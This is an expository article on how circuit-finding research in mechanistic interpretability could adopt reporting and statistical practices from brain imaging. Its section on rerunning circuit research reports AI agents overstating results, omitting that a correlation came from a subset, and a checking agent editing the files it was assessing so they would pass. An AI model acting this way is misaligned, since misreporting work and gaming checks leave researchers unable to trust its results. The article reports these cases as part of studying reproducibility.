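Some researchers have tried to prove things about circuits. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small changes to a set of prompts won't change which edges their method selects. They delete prompts at random, search for a circuit among those that remain, and repeat this many times. An edge is in the circuit if a large enough share τ of the searches select it, and out if a similar share reject it. Otherwise, the method makes no decision. The guarantee covers up to r added, removed or replaced prompts, where

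r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the probability of deleting each prompt. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4. To guarantee stability against four changes, the researchers would therefore have to search with only about a tenth of the prompts at a time.

In GPT-2 Small, this produced circuits with up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary searches at the same or better accuracy. But the method will still certify a mistake that the search makes on every sample. The guarantee also covers only changes to the prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC finds substantially different circuits when researchers change only the order in which it visits each layer's attention heads.

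*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents a method for finding circuits whose output provably stays within a chosen distance of the whole network's for every input in a continuous region. The method can also guarantee this for every replacement signal that inputs in such a region could produce, which partly answers the complaint that an ablation is arbitrary. On four image datasets, all of the method's circuits stayed within the chosen distance across the input region, compared with 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits from an ordinary search.

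They also distinguish four grades of minimality. In the weakest, at least one part of the circuit is essential. In the second, no single part can be removed without losing faithfulness. In the third, no group of parts can be removed together, and in the fourth, no smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the network.

Shi and colleagues' minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it can miss the difference between the second and third grades. Suppose a circuit adds three signals, a, b and −b, to produce a. Removing b or −b alone changes the answer, so both look essential, but removing both leaves the answer unchanged.

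These proofs take a lot of computation. For one set of small image classifiers, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes with a proof and a quarter of a second without one. Current verification tools can't handle the largest models.

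## Which reporting practices carry over from brain imaging?

Statistical tests and proofs can expose a weak circuit, but readers also need to know what choices the researchers made before running them. Neuroimagers wrote rules for reporting such choices, and circuit researchers already follow some of them, though rarely all in one study.

### Justifying the candidates

In "Ten simple rules", Stephan and colleagues accept that infinitely many models could explain any recording. They therefore ask DCM users to build the hypothesis space systematically, by listing the features in which models may differ and combining them. Three possible entry points for a signal and four patterns of modulation, for example, would make 12 models. They also ask users to report:

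- how they chose the regions, and how consistent the locations were across people
- how the hypothesis led to this set of models, and how they defined any families
- which approximation to the model evidence they used
- the result for every model, including the losers
- the connection strengths in the winning model or family.

These rules let readers distinguish networks that were tested and rejected from those that were never tested. They don't enlarge the set of networks tested, and Lohmann and colleagues still objected to its size two years later.

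A circuit paper can state which units it uses, which prompts define the task and what it leaves out of the search. Wang and colleagues did most of this in 2022. They also explained that they didn't average over ordinary prompts from the task because those averages would have preserved the repetition of a name, which the circuit is supposed to detect. They compared their circuit with a simpler one that was also faithful, but they proposed only one algorithm. Comparing rival algorithms is feasible, since Sasaki and colleagues did so in their study of quantities.

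### Families and averages

DCM users began comparing families of models and averaging over models because the best single model often scored only slightly higher than the next. In the epilepsy experiment, pooling models with the same driver corrected the wrong answer in two of the six rats.

Some circuit researchers now average too. In the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe, Mondorf and colleagues made modest gains by averaging edge scores. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, averaging three versions of EAP gave a circuit-model distance of 0.02, compared with 0.03 for each version alone. On multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model, the three versions scored 0.05 to 0.08, and adding a fourth, slower method to the average gave 0.04.

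Averaging heads' scores across search methods differs from Bayesian model averaging, which combines explanations and weights them by their probability. If two heads can substitute for each other, and half the methods pick one while half pick the other, both heads get a middling average score. Readers can't tell from those scores that either head would be enough.

A statement about all the circuits that score well would be a closer counterpart to a family. Researchers might report, for instance, that all 40 circuits within 5% of the model's performance contain a head that copies the remaining name, though not always the same head. Nobody seems to have described a published circuit this way. Anani and colleagues come closest, because their method leaves uncertain edges undecided.

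### Fit and rank

Some researchers, such as Allen and Bielczyk and colleagues, advise reporting a model's absolute fit. This lets readers distinguish a winning model that explains 6% of a recording from one that explains 60%. DCM's developers never asked for this, and the checklist by Stephan and colleagues omits it. They argue that every measure of fit is relative, since even the variance explained compares a model with one that predicts a constant.

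By contrast, circuit researchers usually report faithfulness but less often report how rival circuits would have scored. The competition results show why both are useful. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, random edge scores gave a distance of 0.75, while most of the leading methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. So the leading methods were far better than chance but nearly tied with one another.

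### Repeating the analysis with other settings

DCM users can check whether a result holds under other priors. Neuroimagers more generally recommend multiverse analysis, which means running many reasonable analyses of the same data and reporting all the results. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, a paper on pooling such results, warns that the approach assumes every analysis is correct. That is a strong assumption for circuits, because an ablation may suit one claim but not another.

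Circuit researchers have tried this practice more than most of the others. Miller and colleagues, for instance, rescored the published indirect-object circuit under several ablations. The competition's results for plain EAP show what readers would miss with a single setting:

| Replacement signal used in the search | Distance from GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | AUROC on a model with a known circuit (higher is better) |
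|---|---|---|
| Average signal | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Signal from a paired prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.77 |

The paired prompt looks by far the best in the middle column, but the organisers also used paired prompts to score the circuits, which favours searches that use them. Its advantage disappears in the last column, where the differences are small and probably mean little.

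### Seventy teams, one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, measured how much an fMRI result depends on who analyses it. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people, who had accepted or rejected gambles with an equal chance of a gain and a loss. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses with its usual methods and answer yes or no to each. Each hypothesis linked activity in one brain region to a feature of the task, so the study didn't test DCM.

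No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result, and for three others only 6% did. For the remaining five, the figure was between 21% and 37%. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. For every hypothesis, at least four teams found a significant result, so a researcher who wanted a particular answer could have found a team whose method gave it.

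The teams' brain maps were more alike than their answers. When the organisers pooled the maps, they found support for four of the hypotheses, including three to which most teams had answered no. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, also attributes some of the disagreement to the yes-or-no format. But when the organisers applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, the answers still varied about as much.

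Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to most of the others, and four of those teams had failed to separate the effect of a possible gain from the brain's general response to the task.

Researchers also overestimated how often the teams would report a significant result. Before the results came out, they traded on what share of teams would do so for each hypothesis. Team members predicted 60% on average and outsiders 69%, but the actual average was about 28%.

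Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues measured disagreement between teams but did not solve it. They recommend that researchers share their full maps and code, and that more than one team analyse complex data. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports more agreement between teams using a method that measures blood oxygen with light. At least 80% of its 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses.

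No comparable study of circuits seems to exist. The teams in the 2025 competition worked on shared data, but Arad and colleagues compared the methods' scores, not whether the teams found the same circuit. A comparable study could give many teams the same model and prompts and ask each for a final circuit and a score for every edge. The edge scores would serve the same purpose as the full brain maps. The organisers could also include a model with a planted circuit, which neuroimagers can't do with a living brain.

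### Rerunning circuit research

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large replication so far. It examines 30 pieces of interpretability research: ten attempts by AI agents to replicate published work, ten open-ended projects by AI agents, and ten code repositories written by people. Another AI agent reran the code and filled in a checklist.

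More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. This figure overstates how serious the problems were, because one failed item was enough, the agent checking the projects counted an item as failed if it failed in any of three runs, and the items included needlessly repetitive code. Some failures were serious, though. One agent tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit and wrote that its result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference. The negative value means that the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data.

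In another replication, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. An agent studying unanswerable questions claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating it did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components.

Human experts found 87 failures in the same projects. The checking agent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert checker, so the comparison isn't fully independent. In early runs, the checking agent sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was supposed to assess.

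Publication rules don't catch most of this. On the NeurIPS conference checklist, authors state whether their paper gives enough information to reproduce its main results, but they don't have to release their code. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes a completed copy of the checklist.

### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. Psychologists adopted the practice after many findings failed to replicate. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* describes a project in which researchers repeated 100 experiments and got a positive result in 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals.

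Preregistration stops researchers from presenting a hypothesis they formed after seeing the results as a prediction, but it doesn't make different teams choose the same analysis. The 70 teams all had their hypotheses in advance and still disagreed, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues say that preregistration would not have prevented this.

There seem to be no preregistered circuit studies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions preregistration only as a future opportunity. The practice is also harder to enforce for circuits than for brain scans. A neuroimager can register a plan before anyone has collected the data, but anyone can run GPT-2 Small in private and register a prediction after seeing the result.

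Test data that researchers can't see would solve part of this problem. The competition's organisers kept a private test set with names and objects that aren't in the public data, and teams had to submit their circuits to be scored on it. This protects against tuning a circuit to the test prompts, but researchers could still change their explanation of what the circuit does.

AI research agents make one kind of check easier because they can write down a plan before they start. Bai and colleagues compared plans with the code that followed and found a mismatch in 23% of projects. (For the human repositories, they had to reconstruct the plan from the finished paper, which is a weaker check.)

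### A different kind of evidence

Stephan and colleagues say that a model's validity needs support from outside the model comparison, such as simulations, agreement with other kinds of model, and direct measurements in animals, including electrical recordings and chemical samples from the brain. Reid and colleagues explain that agreement between different methods helps because each method is compatible with only some networks, and only the networks compatible with every method remain plausible. If two methods miss the same things, they are compatible with almost the same networks, so the second adds little.

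This practice has helped DCM more than any checklist has, because the rat recordings could have contradicted the model. Circuit researchers sometimes use it too. Wang and colleagues used the weights of their name mover heads to test whether the heads copy names. They took the signal for a name, passed it through a head's weights as if the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether the same name was among the head's top five outputs. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

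Testing what a head would do if it attended to a name involves no ablation, so the choice of replacement signal can't have produced the result. But researchers still need an intervention to show that the model relies on the head. By contrast, agreement between related search methods, such as EAP and EAP-IG, is weak confirmation.

### Stating the question, the explanations and the error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines several of these practices in one framework. Researchers first state three things:

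- the questions they want an explanation to answer about the network, and how much weight each question has (μ)
- the kinds of explanation they allow, such as subgraphs or linear probes (E)
- how they measure the error in an answer (D).

The total error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest L. If even that one has a large error, no explanation of the allowed kind is adequate. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting the whole set rather than picking one.

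Take the paper's two-unit network again, in which A and B copy the same input and either is enough to make the output 1. Suppose inputs of 0 and 1 are equally common. Ordinary faithfulness asks one question: what is the output when nobody interferes? A richer test gives equal weight to that question and four more, which ask for the output when A is set to 0 or 1, or B is set to 0 or 1. The average errors are:

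| Circuit | One question | Five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both units | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits tie when researchers ask only one question, and choosing the smallest doesn't break the tie because A and B are interchangeable. Only the full circuit has no error on all five questions. When some explanation fits every question perfectly, dropping questions can't reduce the number of explanations that tie for best.

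The paper also calls for a measure of uncertainty, such as how much the explanation changes with new prompts or random seeds, and a comparison with null models. Researchers needn't use the notation, but they should be able to state their three choices. They can still choose a question that favours their preferred circuit, but the framework makes that choice visible, much as "Ten simple rules" does for a DCM user's list of models.

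The paper suggests that researchers could in future put a prior on explanations and report a posterior. The posterior would naturally show ties between explanations, but this approach would also bring the arguments over priors in DCM into circuit research.

The paper's framework excludes exploratory work, which produces hypotheses rather than testing them. It also excludes systems without a fixed distribution of inputs and studies of what human users understand.

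### A report on the indirect-object circuit

Under these rules, a full report on the circuit in GPT-2 Small would need the following items. Published studies already supply many of them.

| Item | For this circuit | Already available? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and prompts | Naming the person who isn't repeated, in sentences from 15 templates | Yes, Wang and colleagues |
| Explanations allowed | Sets of attention heads at particular word positions, with MLP layers intact | Yes, Wang and colleagues |
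| Questions asked | What happens after mean ablation of everything outside the circuit, and after removing the same heads from circuit and model | Yes, Wang and colleagues |
| Error measure | Gap in average logit difference | Yes, Wang and colleagues |
| Leftover error | 0.46 out of 3.56, and up to 3.09 in the hardest test | Yes, Wang and colleagues |
| Rival explanations | Scores for other circuits and other algorithms | Partly: a simpler circuit, but no other algorithm |
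| Other settings | Scores under several ablations and ways of averaging | Yes, Miller and colleagues |
| Comparison with chance | Results against random circuits, and on three stricter tests | Yes, Shi and colleagues |
| Uncertainty | Variation across prompts and repeated searches | Partly: mostly for circuits that automatic searches found |
| Equally good circuits | The whole set, or what its members share | No |
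| Independent evidence | What the heads' weights do to a name | Partly: for the name movers and negative name movers |
| Advance predictions | A public forecast for a new kind of sentence | No |

The available items are spread over several papers. A reader who sees only the headline figure learns that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but not that it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests.

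A careful researcher might report that, on sentences from these templates and with the MLP layers intact, 26 heads reproduce most of GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name under mean ablation. They would also report that the circuit does far better than a random one, that its score changes with the type of ablation, and that a version with about 20% fewer edges does almost as well. This claim is narrower than calling the heads "the circuit for indirect object identification", but the evidence supports it.

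### Is it worth the trouble?

The most obvious objection to these checks is the compute they require. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of them need little, even for large models. Researchers can shuffle labels or rotate a layer's signals without retraining anything, and they can reuse stored signals to estimate uncertainty. This argument is more convincing for probes than for circuits, because a new sample of prompts may require a new circuit search. In the competition, Mondorf and colleagues' averaged methods have results for only the two smallest of the four language models, and the compute required may be one reason.

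Bai and colleagues' experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check each project, while the AI agent usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by AI agents and about an hour for projects by people. So AI could make routine checks practical, provided somebody also checks the AI's work.

Strict rules might also discourage free exploration, which can lead to unexpected findings like the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues came across. Researchers can avoid this problem by exploring some of the sentence templates freely and keeping the others for a test. The rules matter only when researchers present a finding as an established mechanism.

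Some researchers prefer to judge explanations by their practical usefulness. If a circuit lets an engineer fix a fault, these researchers don't much mind whether another circuit would have worked too. The paper takes the same practical view but points out that testing usefulness also requires a baseline and a measure of uncertainty. *Pando*, for instance, could show that circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit only by comparing against an agent without it. Usefulness also depends on the purpose. The dispute over subspace patching showed that an edit can control a model's answer without revealing how the model normally reaches it.
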